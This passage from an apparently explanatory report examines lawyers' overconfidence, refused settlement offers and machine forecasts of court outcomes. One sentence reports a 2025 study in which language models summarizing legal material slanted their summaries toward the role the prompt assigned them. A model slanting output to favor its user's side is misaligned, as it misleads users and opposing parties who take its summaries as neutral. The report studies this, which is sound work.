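The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. But with so few pairs, a true gap of $15,000 would also fit the data, and the difference in settlement rates comes from nine failures to settle in one group and one in the other. The note also contained a warning, but warnings alone do nothing, so the list probably caused the improvement. Babcock and colleagues think the list made students consider evidence they would otherwise have ignored. The students also had no reason to hold back, because neither the opponent nor the judge would see what they wrote.

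Thinking about what could go wrong did not lower practicing lawyers' estimates of their chances. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 212 litigators why they might fall short of their goal in a real case before they estimated their chances of reaching it. Their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as that of 269 lawyers who had not first given reasons. Eighteen of the 212 would not name any reason. The researchers suspect that people with a real stake in a case are harder to correct than students playing a role. In *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, a review of the field, Landeo (2014) concludes that the bias generally persists despite both experience and attempts to correct it.

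### How well lawyers predict their own cases

In one study, 481 lawyers from 44 states each chose a case that they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. They named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned them after the cases ended. On average, the lawyers had put their chances at 64%, but only 57% reached their goals.

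The most confident lawyers overestimated their chances the most. Those who put their chances at 86% or higher succeeded 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, while those who put them at 45% or lower (27% on average) succeeded 48% of the time. Results would usually be less extreme than estimates even if lawyers were unbiased, because very high and very low estimates are partly the result of chance errors. The better evidence of bias is that the average estimate was about 7 points too high.

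In civil cases, most of this excess came from plaintiffs' lawyers, who gave themselves a 65% chance and succeeded in 52% of cases. Defense lawyers also gave themselves 65% and succeeded in 63%. Although the two estimates sum to 130%, they do not show a 30-point belief gap, because the lawyers were describing different cases and a settlement can satisfy the minimum goals of both sides.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as confident as the others and reached their goals about as often. Women were as confident as men but somewhat better calibrated.

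Spamann points out that lawyers choose which side to work for, so these results do not show that representing a client creates the bias. A plaintiffs' lawyer who accepts the claims that look strongest to her will tend to accept those she has overrated, even if her judgment is unbiased on average. The experiments rule out this explanation by assigning roles at random.

### What refused offers show

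*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) is the largest study of actual bargaining. It covers 2,054 California civil cases from November 2002 to December 2005 in which the two sides exchanged settlement figures, failed to agree and went to trial or arbitration. About a fifth of the state's litigators appeared in these cases. Kiser and colleagues compared each result with the last offer each side had refused, and counted a "decision error" when a party did no better than it would have done by accepting.

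| Who made the error | Share of cases | Average last offer by defendant | Average last demand by plaintiff | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 |

Plaintiffs erred more often than defendants, but their errors cost them an average of $43,100, against $1,140,000 for defendants. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud found similar error rates in Californian trials from 1985–86 and 1990–91, where plaintiffs erred in 61% and 65% of cases and defendants in about a quarter.

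The three-fifths of these plaintiffs who did worse at trial were not necessarily foolish to refuse. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $100,000, a trial will cost her $10,000, and the defendant offers $20,000. Going to trial is worth $30,000 to her on average, so she is right to refuse. She will still lose 60% of the time, and each loss will count as a "decision error". A defendant who rightly refuses to pay her $65,000 will make one the other 40% of the time, and it will cost him more. All-or-nothing claims can therefore produce frequent small errors by plaintiffs and rarer, larger ones by defendants even when everyone judges the odds perfectly.

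Comparing average results is a fairer test. Weighted by the number of cases, the table's figures give an average award of about $536,000, an average last offer of $112,000 and an average last demand of $667,000. Before trial costs, plaintiffs as a group therefore gained by refusing the offers, and defendants by refusing the demands. A few very large awards dominate these averages, so they are a poor guide to the typical case. Plaintiffs also gained on average in medical malpractice, where they erred in 81% of cases but the average award, counting losses, was $234,800 against an average offer of $31,280.

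Another problem is that the sample contains only disputes that failed to settle. Suppose that in a large group of cases the plaintiff's true chance is 55%, and that each party's estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low. In a quarter of the cases, the plaintiff estimates 75% and the defendant 35%. If the critical gap is 30 points, only those cases go to trial. Someone who looked only at trials would find that every litigant was too optimistic by 20 points, although the average error across all the disputes was zero. Kiser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and confine their conclusions to cases that a court or arbitrator decided.

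Selection may also explain one of their odder findings. Under section 998 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a party who refuses a formal offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. Plaintiffs erred in 83% of cases where only the defendant had made such an offer, compared with 61% where neither side had. Kiser and colleagues wonder whether the threat of a penalty encourages gambling. A simpler possibility is that cautious plaintiffs accept these offers, leaving the most stubborn in the sample.

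They also looked at cases where one of the lawyers was a trained mediator. Plaintiffs with such a lawyer erred less often, but still in 48.5% of cases, and these lawyers may simply attract different clients. The mediator Jeff Trueman objects that some lawyers define success in ways other than money and would try the same cases again. However, when Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers, only three said their case had gone to trial because of a desire for vindication.

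The refused offers are therefore weak evidence of bias, though they are good evidence that trials often surprise the people who choose them. The lawyers' forecasts are better evidence because 59% of those cases settled, but the lawyers still picked cases they expected to try. The evidence for bias comes mainly from the experiments, where the researchers could observe every pair, including those that settled.

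### Why optimism persists

Lawyers often don't notice their mistakes, which makes it harder to learn from them. In follow-up calls for Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study, 66% of the lawyers said they had reached their goal, but only 57% had reached the goal they originally stated. Of the 208 who fell short, two-thirds were pleased with the result. Babcock and colleagues add that litigants who do notice a bad result can blame the judge, and that it would probably take many bad results to persuade them that their own judgment was at fault.

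Lawyers also have professional reasons to be optimistic. They have a duty to argue zealously for their clients, and confidence helps them win and keep clients. Lawyers who charge by the hour earn more if a case goes on. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also suggest that, because lawyers can influence the outcome of a case, many overestimate their control over it. The researchers contrast them with weather forecasters, who cannot affect the weather.

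Optimism can be profitable in bargaining. Landeo describes a model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which the bias works as a commitment device. A person who overrates her case will turn down a low offer that a more realistic person would take, so the other side may have to offer more.

The running example shows when optimism benefits a litigant. Suppose the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 55% and the parties split the settlement range equally. If both know the true chance, they settle for $60,000. If the plaintiff believes her chance is 75% and the defendant knows the truth, her minimum rises to $65,000 and they settle for $70,000. If the defendant believes her chance is 35% and the plaintiff knows the truth, they settle for $50,000. If both hold these optimistic beliefs, they go to trial, where on average the plaintiff nets $45,000 and the defendant pays $75,000.

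Optimism is therefore worth $10,000 against a realistic opponent and costs $5,000 against another optimist. Optimists would do well among realists and become more common, but they would then meet each other more often and lose the advantage, so neither type would drive out the other. Oren Bar-Gill has used an evolutionary model to explain why optimistic beliefs persist.

An accurate forecast may leave litigants worse off. A plaintiff who lowers her estimate from 75% to 55% while facing a realistic defendant will predict more accurately but receive $10,000 less.

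### How a biased reader may treat a forecast

In the running example, a forecast of 55% would disappoint both parties. The plaintiff, who puts her chance of winning at 75%, may object that the system undervalued her best witness, and the defendant, who puts it at 35%, may object that the system missed the flaw in her evidence. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues warn that lawyers who want a particular result may discount an outside assessment that conflicts with it.

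Trusting only favorable forecasts could do more harm than distrusting all of them. Suppose the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 75% and the defendant puts it at 35%. If the AI forecast were 80%, the plaintiff might adopt it while the defendant dismissed it, and the gap between their estimates would grow from 40 to 45 points.

Lawyers do sometimes listen to outsiders. In a Northern California program where a neutral expert evaluated cases early, lawyers reported changing their initial assessments. These were self-reports, and a neutral expert who can answer objections may be more persuasive than an AI's numerical prediction.

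The experiments suggest that adding a warning to a forecast that litigants tend to be overoptimistic is unlikely to help, because each side will apply it to the other. A long report on the strengths of both cases may give each side more material to select from. A forecast that listed the weaknesses in the reader's own case would be closer to the exercise that worked with students. But those students had to find the weaknesses themselves, and lawyers who tried something similar were no less confident afterwards.

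Timing is harder to fix, because a forecast will nearly always reach people who have already begun to take sides. Students who formed an estimate before they were assigned a side were unbiased, but, as Babcock and colleagues note, someone in a road accident knows from the outset which side they are on.

An AI system can also pick up the bias from the person using it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) tested language models that summarize legal material and found that the summaries leaned towards the interests of whatever role the prompt gave the model. If a plaintiff's lawyer asked for a summary in that role and based a forecast on it, the forecast would look independent but would rest on a summary that already favored the plaintiff.

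## How court outcomes are forecast, and how accurately

Most forecasting systems learn from the records of finished lawsuits, not from one side's summary of a pending case. Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, compares them to actuaries, who estimate an insurer's future losses from its past claims. A system finds patterns linking the features of past cases to their results and applies them to a new case.

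### From court files to a probability

To build their system, for example, Lera and colleagues first gathered the docket sheets and documents from a sample of cases that began between 1996 and 2022. The sample contains 835,190 filings and court orders. A language model then read each document and answered a fixed list of questions, including whether the document ended the case and who had prevailed. If at least 60% of the documents that ended a case agreed on the result, Lera and colleagues recorded it as the outcome; otherwise they dropped the case.

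The researchers then converted each document into 98 numerical features describing the case as it stood at that point. Some are basic facts, such as the area of law, the amount the plaintiff wants, whether the parties are people or companies, and whether a motion to dismiss the case is pending. Others are the past win rates of the judge and the law firms in similar cases.

The remaining features represent the text. An embedding model converts each document into a list of 384 numbers, and documents with similar facts or arguments get similar lists. For each new filing, the system finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases with the most similar records and calculates how often plaintiffs won in each group, much as lawyers ask how similar cases have gone.

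The forecasts come from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with similar results through a series of questions about their features. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

Lera and colleagues trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the remaining 20%, which comprised 20,545 cases and 143,444 documents. For each case, they left out every document dated on or after the day it ended and compared it only with cases that courts had resolved before it began. A random split would have made the test easier, because the model could have learned from cases of the same period as those in the test, while a lawyer advising on a new case can learn only from earlier ones.

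The last step is to check calibration. The tester sorts the forecasts into groups, such as those between 60% and 70%, and compares the average probability in each group with the share of those cases that plaintiffs won. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the plaintiff wins and 0.49 if the plaintiff loses. Lower is better on both measures.

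Good calibration does not imply high accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which a small language model had to pick the correct legal holding or decline to answer. Training on 10,000 questions and their correct answers cut its calibration error from 0.50 to 0.02 and raised its accuracy from 44% to 75%. A second copy, trained only to imitate another system's probabilities, was almost as well calibrated but only 64% accurate.

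For parties in settlement talks, calibration matters more than how often a forecaster names the winner. If the plaintiff's true chance is 55% in each of 100 cases, even a forecaster who knows this will name the winner in only about 55, but 55% is still the right probability to use in bargaining.

Bargainers also need to exclude settlement from a three-way forecast like this one. If the model gives a 30% chance of a win, 25% of a loss and 45% of a settlement, then q, the chance of a win if the case doesn't settle, is 30/55, or about 55%. If 5 of the 25 percentage points for a loss were really private settlements, q would be 30/50, or 60%.

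Sums of money are harder to forecast than winners. Cohen, Dahan and Rule, in *Conflict Analytics*, describe a study that forecast how many months' notice courts award to employees who lose their jobs, with an average error of 2.79 months. An employee with ten years' service typically gets between 8 and 11 months, so the average error is nearly as large as the range the two sides would be arguing about. *Conflict Analytics* attributes part of the difficulty to judges who weigh the same factors inconsistently.

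### Early forecasts

In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard forecast the outcomes of Canadian disputes over real estate tax with a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts that a new case will end as the most similar past cases did. Lera and colleagues' system uses a version of the same idea when it compares a case with 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier ones.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest in which Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared an algorithm with legal experts at predicting Supreme Court decisions in the 2002 term. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as the issue area, the type of party bringing the appeal, and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. The algorithm predicted 75% of the cases correctly and the experts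 59%. Taking a vote among the experts on each case raised their accuracy to 66%.

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from text instead of hand-coded facts. A year later, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model that forecast nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions. It averaged the results of many decision trees and used only earlier terms to predict each new one. It correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of the justices' votes.

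Blackman also ran FantasySCOTUS, a game in which people forecast the Court's decisions. Its best players got up to 85% of cases right, as Blackman recalled in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The top few of many players will have been partly lucky, so the crowd's average is a better measure of human skill.

### Why high accuracies can mislead

Some studies report much higher figures. Alexander cites one that scored 98% on rulings of the French Supreme Court, but it and some other high-scoring studies seem to have used the court's description of the facts and choice of legal citations. Judges and their clerks often write these when they already know the outcome. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride criticized the field for this kind of information leakage in 2023, and Lera and colleagues designed their system to avoid it.

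Suppose a builder sues for an unpaid bill. Before the ruling, the file contains an invoice that the builder calls genuine and the customer calls a forgery. If the judge rejects the claim, the judgment will probably state, as a fact, that the builder had no reliable record of the work. A system that reads this sentence will easily predict the result, but the builder could not have read it when deciding whether to settle.

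Leakage can be harder to spot than this. One feature of Katz and colleagues' Supreme Court model was when the Court issued its decision, which nobody knows in advance. When Stiglitz reran the model on the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 75% of cases correctly, and 73% when limited to the features available at oral argument. The Court reversed the lower court in 73% of that term's cases, so always predicting a reversal would have done just as well.

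An accuracy figure therefore means little without a simple rule to compare it with. In state trial courts, Devin McConnell and colleagues predicted rulings on motions with 64% accuracy, while always guessing the more common ruling would have scored 50%. Their system was less accurate than the rerun Supreme Court model, but it improved more on the simple rule it was compared with.

Many studies also allow only two outcomes, a win or a loss. This suits the settlement calculation, which requires the chance of winning if the case goes to judgment. But these studies test their systems only on cases that reached a judgment, and a system that does well on those may be of little use for the larger number of cases that are still open.

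Training only on decided cases can also bias the forecasts. Suppose that 500 claims are strong, with an 80% chance of winning, and 500 are weak, with a 30% chance. If courts tried all of them, plaintiffs would win 55%. But if 80% of the strong claims and half of the weak ones settle, courts decide 100 strong claims and 250 weak ones, and plaintiffs win 44%. A system trained on those decisions that could not tell strong claims from weak ones would give a new plaintiff a 44% chance instead of 55%, which would undervalue a $100,000 claim by about $11,000 on average.

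Better features reduce this bias, because a system that can recognize a strong claim does not have to rely on the average. Cohen and colleagues also propose training on negotiated outcomes. Their example is New York's arbitration scheme for medical bills after car accidents, where one administrator keeps records of both negotiated and arbitrated cases. But a negotiated sum depends on the parties' bargaining power and costs as well as the merits, so a system trained on such sums would predict what people accept, which may differ from what a court would award.

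The records are often poor. Alexander describes a study that asked several legal research products how many opinions one Texas federal judge, Barbara Lynn, had issued on summary judgment motions in patent cases. The answers ranged from nine to thirty-two. If a judge's true grant rate is 50%, an estimate from nine rulings will typically be off by about 17 percentage points, and one from thirty-two rulings by about 9. State court data, which cover most disputes involving people on low incomes, are often worse.

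In 2023 the large legal research companies mostly sold counts of this kind. LexisNexis, for example, showed how many similar cases a judge had handled and left the prediction to the user, though its Lex Machina product estimated how likely a judge was to grant certain motions. Alexander found it hard to judge how well any commercial tool worked, because access was expensive and the companies did not disclose their algorithms.

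Alexander also warns that a lawyer may have a strong record because they turn down weak cases. The lawyer's involvement would still help predict a win, since it suggests a strong claim, but hiring that lawyer might not improve a plaintiff's odds.

Forecasts may also be accurate because they pick up patterns that should not influence a court. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law*, reports that judges on federal appeals courts dissent more often as a presidential election approaches. The dissent rate averages 8% and is 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the last quarter before the vote. An accurate system would pick up such effects, so Chen considers predictive accuracy a poor test of whether a machine could replace a judge.

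### How predictable ordinary lawsuits are

Lera and colleagues avoided most of these problems. The outcome their model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%.

The 61% is a share of documents, not cases, so a lawsuit with fifty filings counts fifty times as much as a lawsuit with one. Because long cases were harder to predict, counting each case once might give a higher figure.

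The model's accuracy varied across the three outcomes. It rarely predicted a plaintiff win, and 77% of those predictions were correct, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. It identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled, but only 57% of its settlement predictions were correct. These figures imply that it predicted settlement for about two-thirds of all documents.

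Confident forecasts were much more reliable. The model was right 97% of the time when it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, and 95% of the time when it gave a loss a probability above 90%. Well-calibrated forecasts in this range should be right somewhat more than 90% of the time, so these results suggest good calibration at the extremes. But only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. For probabilities in the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time.

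The model's forecasts are least certain in close cases, where Priest and Klein would expect the large belief gaps. The forecasts could still be useful there. In the running example, a calibrated forecast of 55% would be evidence that both sides were too confident.

Some of the measured accuracy may be of little use to the parties. One feature records whether a document describes a settlement as pending. Including it is fair because the parties also have that information, but a forecast of settlement at that stage gives them no new information. Another possible problem is that the training data of the language model that summarized the filings may have included a few of the cases. The effect is probably small, since little is written about most ordinary lawsuits outside the court file.

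The five most useful features all measured how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. The types of parties, the court system and the amount of damages came next. Information about judges and law firms, which legal research companies promote, added comparatively little once the model had the case record. Lera and colleagues caution that judges and lawyers may still matter a great deal, because the filings and the results of similar cases may already reflect their influence.

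Looking up similar cases, which worked better than anything else in the model, is a crude kind of analogy. This bears on Alexander's 2023 argument that machine learning could not reason by analogy, which is central to legal reasoning. The method will work less well for a claim unlike any that came before, which is part of Alexander's worry that prediction could freeze the law.

The model is less accurate in states it was not trained on. When Lera and colleagues trained it on one group of states and tested it on another, 54% of its forecasts were correct. Forecasts for litigants in states with few digitized records are therefore likely to be less accurate than the headline figure suggests.

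### Why some cases stay hard

Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the three outcomes. Entropy is zero if one outcome has a probability of 100% and reaches its maximum, about 1.10, if all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80.

They used this measure to find out when more information helps. A simpler model, with only the basic facts of each case, was correct for 58% of documents, 3 percentage points below the full model. In the easiest cases, the fifteenth of documents with the lowest entropy, the two models disagreed on only 3%, but when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simple one 2%. In the hardest cases, the fifteenth with the highest entropy, they disagreed on 45%, and the simple model was right slightly more often.

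Hard cases may be difficult to forecast for either of two reasons, and the data cannot distinguish between them. The law may not determine the result, so that no amount of evidence would settle it in advance. Or the deciding facts may be missing from the public record, for example because they depend on how a witness performs or on a document that nobody has filed. The second explanation is more encouraging for litigants, because each side has some of the missing facts and could add them to a forecast, though the two sides could then get different forecasts.

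Waiting for more documents does not seem to help much either. Average entropy rises from about 0.77 among the earliest documents to 0.88 among the latest, but only because the easier cases end sooner. Among cases of the same final length, it stays between about 0.82 and 0.84. This is surprising, since one would expect answers, motions and rulings to reveal who is likely to win. Lera and colleagues point out that the parties may still be learning from evidence that never reaches the court file.

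Some kinds of dispute are much easier to forecast than others. Tort cases (claims for injury or other civil wrongs) were the most predictable, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least. Cases with a company on either side were harder to forecast than cases between individuals, and federal cases were harder than state ones, perhaps because state courts handle many routine claims. The characteristics that Lera and colleagues examined explain about 35% of the variation in uncertainty.

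About a quarter of the documents with the lowest entropy came from cases that eventually settled. The share peaked at more than half at low to middling entropy, then fell to about a third at the highest entropy. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, since a forecast with maximum entropy gives settlement a probability of one-third by definition. Lera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a measure of uncertainty that covers only wins and losses. Until someone does, the peak is weak evidence about why cases settle.

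AI could forecast outcomes more accurately than these figures show. All the test cases began before 2023. The model is a standard statistical method that receives a heavily compressed version of each document, whereas a current language model can read the filings in full. The choice of method also made a small difference, since a random forest (the averaging of many decision trees that Katz and colleagues used) reached 63%. Lera and colleagues describe their estimate of predictability as a lower bound.

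### Tests on the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court is convenient for testing forecasts because its filings are public and it issues decisions on a regular schedule. But it is an unusual court, because the justices choose their own cases, tend to take difficult ones, and usually reverse the decision under review.

Stiglitz adapted Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict how each justice would vote. The training data were about a thousand decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. Stiglitz excluded press commentary and everything that happened after the argument. A simulation then combined the probabilities for the nine justices' votes into a probability that the Court would reverse.

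The test was the term that began in October 2024, which the model had not seen in training.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS players, combined | 76% | 81% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, rerun | 75% | 68% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method, rerun | 72% | 68% |
| Always predicting reversal | 73% | 65% |

The human players could follow the news and change their minds until just before a decision, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. But the test covered only 56 cases, so the model's 82% accuracy is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 90%. Its lead over the human crowd was about three cases.

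The model's lead over the simple rule is also uncertain. The model predicted that the Court would uphold the lower court in nine cases and was right about seven of them. Coin tosses would get at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time. The model also missed eight of the fifteen cases in which the Court upheld the decision, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz thinks it defaults to predicting reversal when the signals in a case are weak.

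Calibration may be the more useful result. The model's expected calibration error on individual votes was 0.058, so its probabilities were off by about 6 points on average. Its Brier score was 0.17 (lower is better). Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for someone who is certain of a reversal every time. A more demanding baseline is a forecaster who gives every vote the average 65% chance of reversal, which would score about 0.23.

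Stiglitz also trained a version without the oral arguments. Including the justices' questions greatly improved predictions for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly improved them for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. In an ordinary lawsuit, most settlement talks happen before any judge has asked questions about the merits, so forecasters usually lack this kind of evidence.

The model estimated a chance of reversal a little above 50% for most cases and rated few as near-certain losers. Stiglitz sees this as broad support for Priest and Klein's prediction that contested cases are close. But the justices' preference for difficult cases could produce the same pattern, so the result is only modest evidence about why parties fail to settle.

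### Language models and undecided cases

General-purpose language models need no special training to make forecasts, so a lawyer can give one the briefs and ask for a probability. Testing these models on old cases is risky because the decisions may have been in their training text. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the strongest models can pick the right holding of a case from its citation alone far more often than chance. Hiding the names and citations lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they were not relying mainly on memory in that task. In a forecasting test, though, a model could get a perfect score just by remembering the results.

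Amit Haim and colleagues asked several general-purpose models to predict the outcomes of cases in the Supreme Court's 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly worse than the human crowd that year, as Stiglitz notes. The term ended in mid-2024, so if a model's training text ran beyond that point, some of its correct answers may have come from that text rather than from prediction.

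In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case the Court heard in the term beginning in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so they could not have learned the decisions in training, although a model with web access could have looked them up.

Stillwell and Harrington found some of the predictions surprisingly accurate but concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' skill. Much of the models' success with individual justices came from the Court's ideological divisions, which let anyone who knows the justices' leanings predict many votes without reading the briefs. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Newer models have since outperformed all four, so they may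 not make the same errors.

The wording of the request can matter too. An exercise in the National Law Review gave three legal AI platforms the briefs and argument transcript of a Supreme Court case and told them to decide the case as the Court and to predict each justice's vote. Such a prompt may produce an argument about the correct answer rather than a forecast of what the justices will do, and the two differ when a court is likely to get the law wrong.

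Outside law, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

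These contests mostly concern public events, on which everyone can read the same news. In a typical lawsuit, much of the important evidence is in the parties' own files and their witnesses' memories. A party that gives a language model its own documents can probably get a better forecast than one based on the public record, but the other side will not be able to check or reproduce it.

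## What a forecast seen by both sides does

When a court, a mediator or a service that both parties have agreed to use gives the plaintiff and the defendant the same forecast, each can move its own estimate towards it. Whether they settle depends on how far they move. By contrast, a party has little reason to believe a forecast built from the other side's private files.

### How sharing a forecast closes the gap

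Let q be the forecast and w the weight each party puts on it, meaning the fraction of the distance from its own estimate to q that it moves. The plaintiff's new estimate is (1 − w)p_P + wq, and the defendant's is (1 − w)p_D + wq. When one subtracts the second from the first, wq drops out:

new belief gap = (1 − w)(p_P − p_D)

If both sides give the forecast the same weight w, the gap between their estimates shrinks to (1 − w) times its old size whatever the forecast is, so a forecast of 80% narrows it as much as a forecast of 20%.

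In the running example, the gap is 40 points and the parties can settle once it falls to 30, so a weight of 25% is just enough.

| Weight on the forecast | Belief gap | Settlement range if q = 50% | Settlement range if q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 points | None | None |
| 25% | 30 points | $58,750 only | $66,250 only |
| 50% | 20 points | $52,500 to $62,500 | $67,500 to $77,500 |
| 75% | 10 points | $46,250 to $66,250 | $68,750 to $88,750 |
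| 100% | 0 points | $40,000 to $70,000 | $70,000 to $100,000 |

The weight the parties give the forecast determines how wide the settlement range is, and the forecast itself determines where the range lies and so which side it favors. If both sides adopt the forecast fully, the range is as wide as their combined trial costs, as it is for parties who agree from the start. The plaintiff, who expected to net $65,000 at trial, would settle for between $40,000 and $70,000 after a forecast of 50%, but could get up to $100,000 after a forecast of 80%.

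The formula does not depend on whether the forecast is accurate. Even a randomly chosen number would lead to a settlement if both sides gave it enough weight, but an inaccurate forecast can make the settlement too high or too low. If both sides fully adopt a forecast that is 20 percentage points too low, the plaintiff receives about $20,000 too little. A rise in settlements after a court introduces forecasts is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

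The weight the parties need is 1 minus the ratio of the critical gap to their actual gap. Under the English rule, where the critical gap in the example is about 23 points, they would need a weight of 42% instead of 25%. If the claim were for $300,000 with the same trial costs, they would need 75%. A shared forecast is therefore least likely to lead to settlement when the claim is large and the trial is cheap.

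If both sides give the forecast the same weight, it cannot prevent a settlement that was already possible. When both sides are too pessimistic, the gap is negative, and the forecast moves it towards zero but not past it.

### How much weight a forecast deserves

A rational party would set w by comparing the forecast's accuracy with its own. Suppose the party's estimate of its chances is typically off by σ, the forecast is typically off by τ, and the two errors are unrelated. The combination with the smallest expected squared error then has

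w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The weight w is 50% if the forecast is as accurate as the party, 20% if its typical error is twice the party's, and 80% if its typical error is half the party's. The running example requires a weight of 25%, which is right for a forecast whose typical error is about 1.7 times the party's. So a forecast can be considerably less accurate than the lawyers and still should get enough weight to settle the case.

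That conclusion depends on the errors being unrelated, which is optimistic. The lawyer and the AI have often read the same filings and may have made the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a forecast with 1.7 times the party's error should get a weight of only about 6%. A forecast that adds nothing to what the party already knows should get no weight.

Lawyers' own estimates may be poor enough to justify a high weight. Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, infer from Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' survey that lawyers' confidence was largely unrelated to any superior knowledge. This goes slightly too far, since the most confident lawyers did succeed more often than the least confident. But the two groups' estimates were at least 59 points apart and their results only 22 points apart. A lawyer with a similar record should give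 up well over half of the difference between her estimate and the average for similar cases, and that average is roughly what a simple outcome forecast provides. (The survey measured whether lawyers reached their own goals, so their estimates of winning at trial could be better or worse than this.)

The weight given to a forecast should also vary from case to case. A near-certain forecast deserves a lot of weight, but Lera and colleagues could produce one for only about one document in twenty. Forecasts are weakest in the hard cases where the parties are most likely to be far apart.

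Litigants who overrate their own accuracy will give a forecast too little weight even if they don't care which side it favors. Suppose each party is as accurate as the forecast, so w should be 50%, but believes its typical error is half what it really is. Each then sets w at 20%. In the running example, the gap falls to 32 points and the case still goes to trial.

### When only one side believes the forecast

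Two parties need not use the same weight. If the plaintiff's is w_P and the defendant's is w_D, the new gap is

(p_P − p_D) − w_P(p_P − q) − w_D(q − p_D)

As long as the forecast lies between the two estimates, neither party can widen the gap by moving towards it. At worst, both ignore it and the gap stays the same. If q is 50% and only the defendant moves halfway towards it, the gap falls from 40 points to 32.5, which is still slightly too wide for a settlement.

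A forecast outside the two estimates is more troublesome because it can widen the gap between them. In the earlier example, the plaintiff adopts an 80% forecast and the defendant ignores it. Even if the plaintiff moves only halfway, to 77.5%, the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.425, and the difference between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay grows from $10,000 to $12,500.

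This damage is small and easy to undo, because the forecast is 45 points from the defendant's estimate and only 5 points from the plaintiff's. If the defendant gave the forecast a weight of even 6%, the gap between the two sides' estimates would be no wider than before. With a weight of 28%, the parties could settle.

The greater danger is in cases that were about to settle. Suppose the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 45% and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 25%, so that both would accept any settlement between $35,000 and $45,000. Both then see a forecast of 80%. The plaintiff moves halfway to it, to 62.5%, and the defendant ignores it. The plaintiff now wants at least $52,500, which is more than the defendant will pay, so the forecast has caused a trial. A mediator who knew both estimates could notice that the forecast lay outside their range and check it for mistakes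 before showing it to anyone. But a mediator who shows only some forecasts gives the parties a reason to distrust the ones they see.

Listing the weaknesses of their own case first, as Babcock and colleagues' students did, might make litigants more willing to accept an unwelcome number.

Uneven weights are not always a sign of bias, however. A defendant who has a signed receipt that the plaintiff has forgotten about is right to ignore a forecast that did not account for it.

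### What the parties disagree about

Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, law professors at the University of Toronto, argue that the usefulness of AI depends on what the parties disagree about (summarized in Vivo, Katz and Ruhl, 2024, *A complexity science approach to law and governance*). Parties may disagree about what happened, which legal rule governs the case, or how a rule applies to facts they accept. Niblett and Yoon think AI is most likely to succeed when the parties disagree only about how a rule applies, and they urge caution about its use in litigation more broadly.

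Splitting the running example into questions of law and fact shows why. Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning if the court accepts her version of events and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The plaintiff thinks there is an 81% chance that the court will believe her, and the defendant thinks there is a 31% chance. Their overall estimates are then about 75% and 35%, as before. An AI system that had read every precedent could confirm the 90% and the 10%, but the gap would remain because the parties already agree about the law.

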